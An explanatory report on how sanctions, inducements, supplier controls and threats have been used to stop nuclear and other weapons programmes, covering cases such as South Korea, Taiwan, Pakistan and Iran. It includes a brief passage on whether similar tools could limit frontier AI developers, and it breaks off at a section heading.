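# Using sanctions and negotiation to halt weapons programmes, and whether the same tools could halt AI developers

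## What does it mean to halt a weapons programme, and what tools are used?

Since 1945 governments have repeatedly tried to stop others from building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. They have withheld equipment, cut aid and trade, offered reactors and alliances in return for restraint, and occasionally bombed weapons facilities. Most research deals with nuclear weapons. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) counts 34 cases of nuclear proliferation. Fourteen of the states involved faced economic or military threats over their programmes, in 21 attempts to coerce them.

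Scholars call it nuclear reversal when a government slows or ends its pursuit of nuclear weapons, or gives up weapons it already has. In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. Levite argued in *Never Say Never Again* that these never appeared because many governments reversed course, refrained or hedged. He gave most of the credit to a political climate that the United States had created, and warned that some of these governments might start again.

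### The stages of a nuclear programme

A nuclear weapons programme begins with research. Physicists and engineers train, often abroad, and learn to run a small reactor and handle uranium. A civilian programme looks much the same at this stage.

The state then needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) calls this the major technical barrier to a bomb. A state can overcome it in two ways.

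One route to a bomb is enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that a uranium bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), power reactors typically use uranium containing less than 5 per cent uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent.

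Most of the effort in reaching these percentages comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 3.5 per cent, a plant must remove 800 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 200. Reaching 20 per cent means removing another 165, and reaching 90 per cent only about 27 more. This calculation ignores the uranium-235 that a real plant loses along the way. A country that can make reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

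The other route is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel burns. Reprocessing separates it from the spent fuel. This is chemically easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* notes that the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

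Weapon design comes next, though it often overlaps with the previous stage. Most states could draw a plausible blueprint, but building a working device is harder because explosives must compress the core evenly, and fast electronic circuits must fire them at the same instant. Iraq worked on these parts for several years but had not succeeded by the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Testing then shows whether the parts, and finally the whole device, work reliably. Delivery by aircraft is simpler than delivery by missile, which requires a warhead small enough to fit the nose cone and tough enough to survive the flight.

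Public debate tends to reduce all this to one number, breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It doesn't include the remaining steps to a weapon. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week", but three years earlier a State Department official had told the Congressional Research Service that the remaining steps would take Iran about a year. Breakout time is also based on a state using its declared plants, but American analysts long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

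### What inspectors can see

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons and keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy. An enrichment plant is therefore lawful if its owner declares it and uses it for peaceful purposes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that states keep that promise. Its inspectors audit a state's nuclear material and visit its facilities to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb being made, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or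 more). It estimates that turning highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components takes seven to ten days, against three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors need to detect diversion of the more dangerous material sooner.

The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance. After inspectors found undeclared material in some states with full safeguards agreements, its board approved a stronger model protocol in 1997. Even so, safeguards only detect breaches. Inspectors can report what they find, and other governments must decide what to do.

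### Freeze, cap and rollback

A freeze stops further work on the activity it covers. A freeze on producing fissile material idles the centrifuges or the reactor, but the machines and any existing stock remain in place, and design work can continue in an ordinary office building. A freeze on testing allows production to continue but denies the developer (the government or body building the weapon) proof that its design works.

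A cap limits a capability to an agreed level. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the best-known example. It allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium, but only to 3.67 per cent, with fewer centrifuges and a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. The negotiators chose these limits so that, for at least ten years, breakout would take at least a year. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the US National Security Council at the time, later explained that the year was meant to give other governments time to respond. Because a cap lets civilian work continue, it needs inspection for as long as it lasts.

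In a rollback, a state gives up capability it already has by shipping out its enriched uranium, dismantling centrifuges or taking warheads apart. Knowledge is much harder to remove. State Department officials estimated that if Iran had returned to the 2015 limits after exceeding them, its breakout time would have risen but stayed under a year, because its engineers had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges.

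Researchers use these words more loosely than the definitions suggest. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, counts any reduction in a programme as rollback, "even small steps away from a nuclear weapon". Pauly counts a closed facility, a cancelled contract or the admission of inspectors as a concession, even if it proved temporary. Both choices are defensible, but they produce many more successes than counting only abandoned programmes would.

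### The tools

**Denial of supplies** means that exporting states agree not to sell what a weapons programme needs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main group of such exporters, keeps one list of items made for nuclear use and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its conditions are strictest for enrichment and reprocessing plants. A text of the guidelines published by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012) bars their sale to any state outside the NPT or in breach of it. Denial makes a programme slower and more expensive, but it becomes less effective as technology spreads. Petrovics cites the physicist Scott Kemp's argument that centrifuge technology, exotic half a century ago, is now within reach of even weak states.

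**Cuts in aid and trade** are meant to convince the target that the weapon is not worth the loss of income, loans or arms deliveries. The harm depends on how much the target previously bought, sold or borrowed, and on whether others replace what it loses. Measures that the UN Security Council imposes under Article 41 of the UN Charter bind every member state. Measures can be comprehensive, covering a whole economy, or targeted at particular people, firms or sectors, which spares more of the population.

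**Financial sanctions** block payments and freeze assets. In August 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue held in South Korean banks in exchange for five detainees. The money moved to Qatar, but after Hamas attacked Israel that October, the United States pressed Qatar to freeze it again before Iran had used any of it. **Secondary sanctions** penalise third parties that deal with the target. A bank in a neutral country will usually stop handling Iranian payments if it could otherwise lose access to the American financial system. This lets a country with a large economy enforce its policy far beyond its borders, which often annoys its allies.

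**Inducements** are benefits offered in return for restraint, such as aid, power reactors, trade or diplomatic recognition. Petrovics argues that an offer of lasting cooperation has material value and also suggests that the giver is not planning an attack. A common objection is that nuclear assistance can end up in a weapons programme. India is the usual example. The United States was its leading supplier of nuclear technology and materials from 1955 to 1965. Pauly distinguishes inducements from the lifting of sanctions, because ending a punishment is different from giving a gift. The distinction is useful because a target may doubt that the punishment will end, however generous the gifts on offer.

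**Security guarantees** address the fear that makes a government want nuclear weapons. A protector promises to defend an ally, which then has less need of its own deterrent. The protector can also put pressure on the ally by threatening to withdraw the promise. An adversary can offer only a pledge not to attack.

**The threat of force** stands behind many negotiations. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* argues that rewards and sanctions reverse nuclear programmes best when used together and in the "shadow of war". The reviewer, Vivek Thangam, objects that fear of attack is part of the reason states seek nuclear weapons. Petrovics makes the same point, and notes that Iraq redoubled its efforts after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. The disagreement is partly about timing, since a threat may push a government to negotiate now but also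 convince it that it should have built the weapon sooner.

### Stopping, preventing and slowing

Compellence is the use of threats to make a target stop or undo something. It is harder than deterrence, which aims to keep the target from starting. A deterrer can wait, but a compeller usually has to act first, often by imposing a penalty and keeping it in place until the target complies. The compeller also has to persuade the target that the penalty will end if it does. Pauly calls that promise coercive assurance, and he thinks its absence explains many refusals that others blame on weak threats. Most cases in this literature involve compellence, because other countries generally notice a programme only once it is under way.

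Sanctions also differ in whether they come with a demand. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, which draws on 56 episodes, distinguishes measures meant to coerce a change of behaviour, to constrain the target by restricting goods and money, or mainly to signal disapproval. A simple test for coercion is whether the target can do something to end the penalty. In November 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned people and firms that had procured missile propellant ingredients for Iran, which could slow Iranian missile production whatever the government in Tehran decided. A constraint can therefore succeed without the target giving way, whereas coercion fails if the target doesn't change its behaviour, even if it causes great hardship. Many measures do some of both, which makes it easy for a government to claim success by whichever standard suits it.

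### Twelve cases

The concession dates for the nuclear cases below follow Pauly, except for Argentina and Brazil, whom he does not list as targets.

| Case | Main tools | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | US pressure on a dependent ally | Conceded from 1981 |
| Taiwan | US pressure on a dependent partner | Conceded 1976–81, and again from 1988 |
| Pakistan | Supply denial, US aid cuts | No concession; tested in 1998 |
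| India | Supply denial, sanctions after the 1998 tests | Tested in 1974 and 1998; keeps its arsenal |
| South Africa | Supply denial, sanctions mostly over apartheid | Built a secret arsenal, then dismantled it after 1989 |
| Argentina and Brazil | Supply denial, mutual inspection | Renounced nuclear explosives in a 1991 agreement |
| Iraq | Air strike, war, UN sanctions and inspections | Destroyed its programme after 1991; sanctions stayed |
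| Libya | Sanctions, secret talks | Gave up its programme in 2003 |
| North Korea | Sanctions, offers of aid and reactors | Freeze 1994–2003; first test in 2006; now has an arsenal |
| Syria (chemical) | Threat of US strikes, US–Russian deal | Gave up its declared stock from 2013; chemical attacks continued |
| Soviet Union (biological) | 1972 treaty without inspections, private protests | Continued in secret; Russia admitted it in 1992 |
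| Iran | Sanctions, talks, air strikes | Partial halt 2003–5; cap 2015–18; no settlement by April 2026 |

The middle column does not always explain the outcome in the last one. Pauly thinks the South African government's wish not to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority successor is enough to explain why it dismantled them. He notes that governments considered coercing India before it had the bomb but decided against it, so the case is weak evidence that pressure fails.

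Governments, researchers and some employees of AI companies have called for limits on the most advanced AI systems, which has led people to ask whether the tools above could enforce them. The idea appeals partly because only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can build such systems, and they need very large numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of manufacturers. Outsiders might be able to count, withhold or cap these chips as they would fissile material in a nuclear programme. But AI development differs from a nuclear programme in that the developer is usually a company rather than a state, its product has millions of civilian users, and no counterpart to the IAEA has a right to inspect.

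## How often do sanctions stop a weapons programme, and which states give way?

Sanctions seldom stop a nuclear weapons programme once it has begun. In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States penalised a programme already under way. Three of them succeeded, or about 14 per cent. Miller nevertheless argues that sanctions are a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons, mainly because the threat of them deters governments from ever starting a programme.

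In *Roundtable XI-9*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debate Miller's book with him. Most of them accept that the threat of sanctions mattered. They disagree about how much of the slow spread of nuclear weapons it explains, and whether rewards, treaties or export controls explain more.

### The record of imposed sanctions

Even favourable counts of economic sanctions in general show more failures than successes, and by the 1990s several political scientists had concluded that sanctions hardly work as a means of coercion. Governments kept imposing them. The UN Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two targets in its first four decades, Rhodesia and South Africa, but approved measures against eight more between 1990 and August 1994.

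The nuclear record is no better. Matthew Fuhrmann, who reviewed Miller's book for the roundtable, lists South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002 among the notable failures. He also discusses four states that backed down after sanctions: South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and, "at least temporarily", Iran. Miller counts only three successes, which Fuhrmann does not identify, so at least one of these four must fall outside Miller's count, perhaps Iran, whose retreat did not last. Counting all four would raise the success rate only to 18 per cent.

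A looser definition of success, such as Pauly's, would raise the success rate further. Jacob (2023), a dissertation on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, distinguishes between programmes that slowed, stopped or went into reverse. It concludes that sanctions sometimes played a significant part in ending programmes, by limiting a government's resources or changing its reasons for wanting the weapon. Shortages of money and parts can also add years to a programme that eventually succeeds, and a count of abandoned programmes leaves out that delay.

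### Why the success rate misleads

More importantly, the 22 cases are not a fair sample. They include only governments that went ahead despite the risk of sanctions, and these tend to be either very determined or hard to hurt. Scholars call this a selection effect. Fuhrmann compares it to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets police write, which ignores the drivers who slowed down.

Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 20 governments would start a nuclear weapons programme if nobody threatened them. The United States credibly threatens sanctions, and the 14 governments with the most to lose decide not to start. The other six go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. Imposed sanctions have succeeded in one case out of six, or 17 per cent. But the policy as a whole has prevented 14 programmes and ended one, a success in 15 cases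 out of 20, or 75 per cent.

More generally, let *d* be the share of states that would otherwise start a programme but are deterred by the threat, and *s* the share of the remainder that stop once sanctions begin. The policy then prevents or ends a share *d* + (1 − *d*)*s* of these programmes. In the example, *d* is 0.7 and *s* is one-sixth, which gives 0.75. Observers can measure *s* fairly easily but can rarely measure *d*, because a government that decides against a bomb has little reason to announce that it considered building one.

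The visible success rate can even fall as the policy improves. Imagine that the same 20 governments do not believe the threat, so that all of them start. When the sanctions arrive, the 14 vulnerable governments realise their mistake and stop, along with the one that stopped before. Imposed sanctions now succeed in 15 cases out of 20. The rate looks far better than 17 per cent, although the final number of programmes is the same and the United States has had to punish 20 countries instead of six. (This assumes that stopping a programme is as easy as never starting one. In practice a programme acquires staff, budgets and political friends.)

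However, a low success rate cannot prove that deterrence is working. Suppose only six governments ever wanted a bomb, the threat of sanctions deterred none of them, and one gave up because a new leader did not want one. Imposed sanctions would again appear to succeed in one case out of six.

| | Believable threat | Threat nobody believes | Useless sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that want a programme | 20 | 20 | 6 |
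| Decide not to start because of the threat | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Start | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Stop after sanctions begin | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Apparent success rate of imposed sanctions | 17% | 75% | 17% |
| Programmes that sanctions really prevented or ended | 75% | 75% | 0% |

A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions cannot tell the outer two columns apart. Doing so requires evidence about governments that never started a weapons programme.

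If the selection argument is right, imposed sanctions should also work better against governments that did not expect them. Suppose a government values its programme at 10 units, thinks it would lose 30 under sanctions, and puts the chance of sanctions at one in five. The expected loss is 6, so it starts. If the United States then imposes the sanctions, the government faces the full loss of 30 and should stop. A government that expected the sanctions and started anyway has no such reason to change its mind.

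Imposed sanctions should therefore work mainly on governments that misjudged them. Miller identifies two ways a government can misjudge sanctions, and Fuhrmann matches these to the four states that backed down. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the United States had a firm sanctions policy, so they had little reason to expect punishment. Iraq and Iran may have expected American penalties, but not that so many other countries would join in.

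All this assumes that the punishment ends when the programme does. If the government in the example expects to lose the 30 units whatever it does, it may as well keep the programme. Miller discusses this problem in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the American think tank CNAS. He argues that the United States kept punishing governments that had limited their programmes, or turned on them later, citing Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. His suggested remedies include prompt sanctions relief backed by export credits, and being willing to settle the nuclear question before other disputes. His point is close to Pauly's about coercive assurance.

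### What happened after the late 1970s

Miller's main evidence comes from governments that never started a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the US Congress passed a series of laws that required penalties for states that took certain steps towards a bomb. The laws made it harder for a president to overlook an ally's programme for the sake of a military base or a trade deal, and Miller treats 1976 as the point after which the threat of sanctions was credible.

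*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) tests the argument using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American sanctions episodes. The key variable is dependence on the United States, which in the book covers trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. If the threat of sanctions deters states, dependent states should have become less likely than others to start a programme once the sanctions laws were in place.

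Miller (2014) reports in his doctoral thesis that dependent states were less likely to seek a bomb from the late 1970s onwards, and that this explains most of the worldwide decline in new programmes. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller says no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s.

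The study is strong because it combines the two comparisons. Miller finds a change that is concentrated among dependent states and begins at about the time his theory predicts. If governments everywhere had simply lost interest in nuclear weapons, new programmes should have dwindled among independent states too. And if dependent states had always been less inclined to build a bomb, that would not explain why their behaviour changed in the late 1970s.

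However, governments rarely decide to start a nuclear weapons programme, so much of the statistical result depends on a dozen or two decisions, and reclassifying a few could change it. The data also show what governments did, but not why. Julia Macdonald notes in her review that Miller often infers from a government's compliance that it believed the threat. But a government can believe a threat and defy it for domestic reasons, or comply for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Miller agrees that the book needed more evidence from inside the target governments, and blames closed archives and language barriers.

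The historian Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat was as firm as Miller claims. The Johnson administration decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. Jimmy Carter used waivers to keep supplying India with reactor fuel after Congress tightened the law in 1978. Washington stayed publicly silent about a suspected South African test in 1979. Sarkar also argues that the United States was losing economic power in the 1970s and needed its allies' help to manage the world economy, which left it less able to punish them.

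Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but argues that policy changed a great deal. Before 1964 the United States considered helping France acquire nuclear weapons, but afterwards it threatened and punished even its allies. Sarkar's exceptions seem to limit the theory more than they refute it, because most concern states such as India, South Africa and Pakistan, which depended on the United States much less than South Korea or Taiwan did. But they also suggest that a government could escape the threat by making itself useful.

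### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea relied on American troops to deter an attack from the North. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions, and the government of Park Chung-hee began to explore building its own nuclear bomb. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would have allowed it to separate plutonium.

American officials pressed Seoul to cancel the purchase during 1975, and they had considerable economic leverage. The United States was South Korea's largest trading partner and took 26 per cent of its exports. Japan, the second largest, might have joined any sanctions. By the late 1970s South Korea owed about $20 billion abroad, mostly to American and Japanese banks, so even a quarrel that frightened its lenders could have done serious damage. It also wanted American finance for nuclear power stations while oil prices were soaring.

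South Korea cancelled the reprocessing plant, the programme's most important facility, in January 1976, without the United States having to impose the sanctions it had threatened. Some research continued afterwards, which helps explain why Pauly dates South Korea's concession only from 1981.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have been no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, even though a civilian nuclear industry brings a country technically closer to a bomb. He attributes this to the monitoring such programmes attract, which can reveal weapons work, and to the fact that they give other countries something valuable to cut off.

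Taiwan was in a similar position, with a powerful enemy across the water and an American protector that was improving relations with that enemy. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 not to reprocess spent fuel, and over the following years it gave up equipment, but it later quietly resumed the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been passing information to the CIA, fled to the United States. At Washington's insistence, Taiwan then closed the research reactor at the centre of the programme.

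Taiwan depended on the United States and so gave way each time the Americans confronted it, but this did not stop it from trying again. Macdonald suggests that, even if Taiwan believed the American threats, it might have carried on because it feared that the United States would abandon it whether or not it complied, or because it thought it could hide the work. Either way, the threat of sanctions could work only to the extent that American intelligence could detect what Taiwan was doing.

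Neither reversal is necessarily permanent. *Nuclear U Turns*, a study of the two cases, warns that either government could change course if it faced different threats, fell out with Washington, or came to believe "that no one is watching". Both countries still have capable engineers and civilian nuclear expertise, so their restraint depends on continuing political choices as well as on what they dismantled decades ago.

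### Pakistan

Pakistan began its programme in 1972, after losing a war with India and, with it, the territory where half its population lived. India's nuclear test two years later made it more determined. Like South Korea, it ordered a reprocessing plant from France. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1977 and pressed the French to pull out, which they did in 1978. Pakistan continued with uranium enrichment, which eventually gave it a bomb, and the United States cut aid again in 1979.

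That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States needed Pakistan as a base from which to arm the Afghan resistance, and first Carter and then Ronald Reagan offered military aid despite the nuclear programme. Congress waived the sanctions. The United States reimposed them only in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and it could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

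Pakistan differed from South Korea partly because it depended less on the United States. No American troops defended it, and its leaders had seen in 1971 that American friendship would not save them from India. But the larger difference in the 1980s was that the United States also depended on Pakistan. How much a target would lose from a rupture is little guide to how much the coercer would lose, and both governments could see that Washington would not give up its proxy war in Afghanistan to stop the Pakistani bomb.

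Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews American efforts in Pakistan, South Korea, Iran and Brazil during the 1970s and calls the record mixed. He attributes this partly to Washington not consistently putting nonproliferation ahead of its other interests. As a result, Pakistan's programme matured for a decade with little economic penalty. The sanctions of 1990 then had to roll the programme back, whereas freezing it might have been enough in 1979.

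### Dependence, ruling coalitions or protection?

Miller argues that South Korea and Taiwan gave way because they had so much to lose. Two other political scientists explain their decisions differently.

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen links rulers' nuclear choices to how they stay in power. Rulers whose support depends on exports, foreign investment and growth tend to avoid a nuclear weapons programme because it would alarm their trading partners and lenders. Those who rely on protected industries, the armed forces and appeals to national self-reliance lose much less from isolation. Solingen uses this difference to explain why nuclear programmes became rarer in East Asia and persisted in the Middle East.

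Her theory overlaps with Miller's, as Sarkar points out, because outward-looking governments usually trade heavily with the United States. The two theories differ on whether a threat is needed. If an outward-looking coalition were enough, South Korea and Taiwan should not have started programmes, because both were already pursuing export-led growth by the early 1970s. The timing favours Miller's theory, since both stopped only after the United States made clear that the programmes would put that growth at risk.

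But Solingen explains why some states have so little to lose, which Miller largely takes as given. A government that intends to build a bomb has good reason to first trade less with the United States, borrow less from its banks and accept less of its aid. Low dependence may then be partly a result of nuclear ambition, which would make its effect on proliferation look larger than it is.

North Korea, one of the most isolated states in the world, fits either theory reasonably well. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), which Miller wrote with Vipin Narang, compares how well various theories would have predicted the country's success in getting the bomb. Theories that stress a state's security environment, access to foreign technology or type of regime do poorly, while those that stress its orientation towards the world economy and the United States do better but still leave part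 of North Korea's behaviour unexplained.

Gene Gerzhoy considers military protection stronger leverage than money. His *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that the United States stopped West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons by threatening to withdraw the forces that defended it. West Germany was rich and technically advanced, and it faced a Soviet army across its eastern border. In a 1957 memorandum, the CIA judged it "almost certain" that if France began to build nuclear weapons on its own, West Germany would follow, despite agreements that forbade it to.

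For several years the United States tried to satisfy West Germany with a share in a joint NATO nuclear force. It dropped the idea after China's nuclear test in 1964 and backed what became the NPT, which would bar West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The West German government disliked the treaty but signed it in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Gerzhoy argues that it had little choice, because no other ally could have replaced the American army.

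The West German case came before the sanctions laws of the 1970s, so the United States could evidently make a credible threat without those laws when it had troops to withdraw. The case also shows that Miller's measure of dependence is ambiguous, because it counts American troops alongside trade and aid. Troops give the United States leverage, but they also make the host country safer and so reduce its wish for a bomb. A statistical link between American troops and nuclear restraint could reflect either effect. The timing slightly supports Miller's argument, since South Korea and Taiwan both began programmes while under American protection, and no similar ally has started one since the laws came in.

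A threat to withdraw protection is also risky. It works if the ally believes that the troops will stay as long as it complies. An ally that expects them to leave anyway has more reason to build its own deterrent. South Korea reacted in both ways within a few years. The troop withdrawal of 1971, which was not tied to its nuclear behaviour, helped to start its weapons programme, while conditional pressure helped to stop its reprocessing plant. Macdonald argues that if the United States pulls back from its alliances now, it will lose influence over its allies' nuclear choices while giving them a motive to reconsider those choices.

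The states that gave way relied on the United States for both money and protection, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Protection probably mattered more, since West Germany yielded despite its strong economy, and Taiwan and South Korea faced enemies that trade could not hold off. Governments that relied on the United States for neither were much more likely to hold out against American sanctions, and the United States needed many other countries to join in against them.

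### Do rewards work as well as threats?

Andrew Coe argues in his review, on economic grounds, that sanctions and inducements should work equally well. Sanctions lower the value of pursuing a bomb, and inducements raise the value of not pursuing one. If a government values its programme at 10 units, a penalty of 12 for continuing gives it the same reason to stop as a reward of 12 for stopping. Either will fail if the government doubts that its behaviour affects what it receives.

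Coe reads *Stopping the Bomb* as claiming that inducements work less well than sanctions, and thinks the evidence supports a different conclusion. He argues that France and Pakistan turned down American offers because both expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped. Miller replies that he makes "no sweeping claim" of this kind. He accepts that inducements were important in Iran, and thinks that something more valuable, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked in Pakistan. Their views are closer than the exchange suggests, and neither claims to have shown how well a generous and believable offer would have worked.

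A government that makes a successful threat never has to carry it out, whereas a successful offer has to be honoured. An offer may also encourage other governments to start programmes in the hope of being rewarded for stopping. But if a threat fails, the government that made it has to maintain sanctions, perhaps for decades, against a target that is poorer, angrier and less dependent on it than before.

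Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, goes further than Coe and argues that inducements are usually the better tool. In his theory, threats and offers work by strengthening factions in the target country that want to comply. He finds that inducements succeeded in South Korea, North Korea and Libya, while sanctions succeeded only in South Korea and provoked escalation in the other two. He concludes that either tool can work on an ally, though inducements are more likely to secure lasting cooperation, and that sanctions on an adversary are less effective and riskier.

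Three cases are too few to settle the matter, particularly since all three governments accepted some nuclear restraint. Inducements might look less effective in a study of governments that refused every offer. The effect of rewards is also hard to judge in countries that had already spent years under sanctions, because sanctions relief was often part of the offer's appeal. The contrast between allies and adversaries is more persuasive because it agrees with what Miller found by a different method.

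*Securing guarantees*, a dissertation on alliances and proliferation, argues that great powers threaten sanctions where they can impose them and offer stronger security guarantees where they cannot. If so, rewards go disproportionately to governments that threats cannot move. A simple comparison of success rates would then understate how well rewards work, for much the same reason that a count of imposed sanctions understates how well threats work.

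Rupal Mehta finds that sanctions and rewards work best together. The threat gives a leader a reason to stop, and the reward helps partly by letting him save face with the generals and scientists who wanted the weapon. The finding fits the case of South Korea, where the United States combined its threats with continued protection and help with civilian nuclear power. It also fits Coe's logic, because the two incentives add up. If a programme is worth 10 to a state, a penalty of 6 and a reward of 6 outweigh it together, though neither would alone.

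### Treaty membership and supplier controls

The decline in new programmes since the 1970s has other possible causes. The NPT came into force in 1970, only a few years before the American laws, and most countries have since joined it. Fuhrmann asks whether Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 might reflect the effect of the treaty. Adding a second dividing line at 1970 to the statistical model would hardly help to separate the two effects, because the periods after 1970 and after 1976 overlap so much.

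Miller has a partial answer. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, after the NPT was in place but before the sanctions laws were. Several of the countries that most worried the US, including West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil, also delayed ratifying the NPT. And when Miller includes both NPT ratification and dependence in his model, each separately reduces the likelihood that a state will pursue nuclear weapons. So the NPT seems to matter, but it does not explain the whole pattern.

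Governments choose whether to ratify, and a state that has already decided against nuclear weapons loses little by promising not to build them. Part of the difference between members and non-members must therefore come from the kind of state that joins, which is another selection effect.

The NPT and sanctions may support each other. The treaty prescribes no penalties, but Paul, in *Strengthening the non-proliferation regime*, describes sanctions as an implicit option within the wider system of nonproliferation rules. He traces the idea to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have punished violators. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty makes it easier to justify sanctions and to persuade other countries to take part, because it defines what states may not do. Miller adds that the United States did much to create the treaty and pressed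 others to ratify it, so some of the treaty's effect is due to American policy.

Supplier controls began in the same period, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in the mid-1970s. Macdonald wonders how much of the change after 1976 was due to them, although she notes that by some accounts the group had little effect until the 1990s. Sarkar thinks the controls were weak at the time because much nuclear technology has civilian uses and European governments and firms were eager to sell it. She sees this as evidence against the claim that American policy as a whole was effective.

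Seven countries, including Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq and Brazil, obtained enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980, according to Miller's reply. He knows of no clear case after 1980 in which a European government sponsored such a transfer. This suggests that export controls eventually worked, at least on governments. But Miller doubts that they explain which states started programmes. The Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the suppliers' group, so its rules should have hindered every aspiring nuclear state. Yet the states that no longer started programmes were those aligned with the United States.

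Coe thinks this account leaves out the Soviet Union. He and Jane Vaynman argue that each superpower could have let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, but knew the other would respond in kind. Both would then have lost influence over their allies without gaining an advantage, so they cooperated to keep the weapons from everybody. Miller disputes part of Coe and Vaynman's evidence about why American policy changed in the 1960s. Even so, Soviet restraint would help explain why few Soviet allies sought the bomb, which American sanctions can't easily explain.

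The effects of these policies are hard to separate because governments used them together. American law penalised exporters of sensitive technology as well as the states that bought it, so the threat of sanctions helped make supplier controls work. Two years of American pressure on Pakistan failed to stop its planned reprocessing plant, but American pressure on France, the supplier, led it to withdraw from the project. This did not stop Pakistan's enrichment programme.

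## At what stage of a programme can a deal be struck?

South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant before building it. Pakistan was already working on enrichment when the United States cut its aid in 1979, and it carried on. The two countries differed in how much they depended on Washington, but timing may also have mattered. Several political scientists have studied the effect of timing using bargaining theory, which treats a weapons programme as something a government might give up in exchange for concessions. One influential conclusion is that a deal is easiest to reach when the programme has barely begun or is nearly finished, and hardest in between.

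### The price of stopping

A deal is possible only if the coercer expects to lose more without an agreement than the target expects to gain by carrying on. Otherwise, the coercer will not offer enough to make the target stop.

An invented example shows how the offer needed for a deal grows as a programme advances. Suppose a bomb is worth 100 to the target, and sanctions will cost it 15 if it continues. Early on, the programme has a 30 per cent chance of success and needs another 10 in spending. Carrying on is worth 30 − 10 − 15 = 5, so the target should accept an offer of 5. Later, the chance of success is 80 per cent and only 5 remains to be spent. Carrying on is now worth 80 − 5 − 15 = 60, so the target asks for 60. The increase comes entirely from the higher chance of success and the lower remaining spending.

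The most the coercer would pay rises too. If the target getting a bomb would cost the coercer 100, and maintaining sanctions costs it 5, it should pay up to 35 early on and 85 later. Halfway through, when the programme has a 55 per cent chance of success and the target has 7 left to spend on it, the target would accept 33 and the coercer would pay 60. Some price therefore suits both governments at every stage. The gap between the least the target would accept and the most the coercer would pay equals what the two would save by making a deal. Early on that is 30, made up of 10 in programme costs and 20 in sanctions costs.

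Each government must also expect the other to keep its word. The target could take the payment and go on working in secret. The coercer could stop paying, or attack, once the target has dismantled its plants. Pauly argues that making the coercer's threat more believable also makes the target more afraid of such a betrayal, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma.

### Why would paid restraint last?

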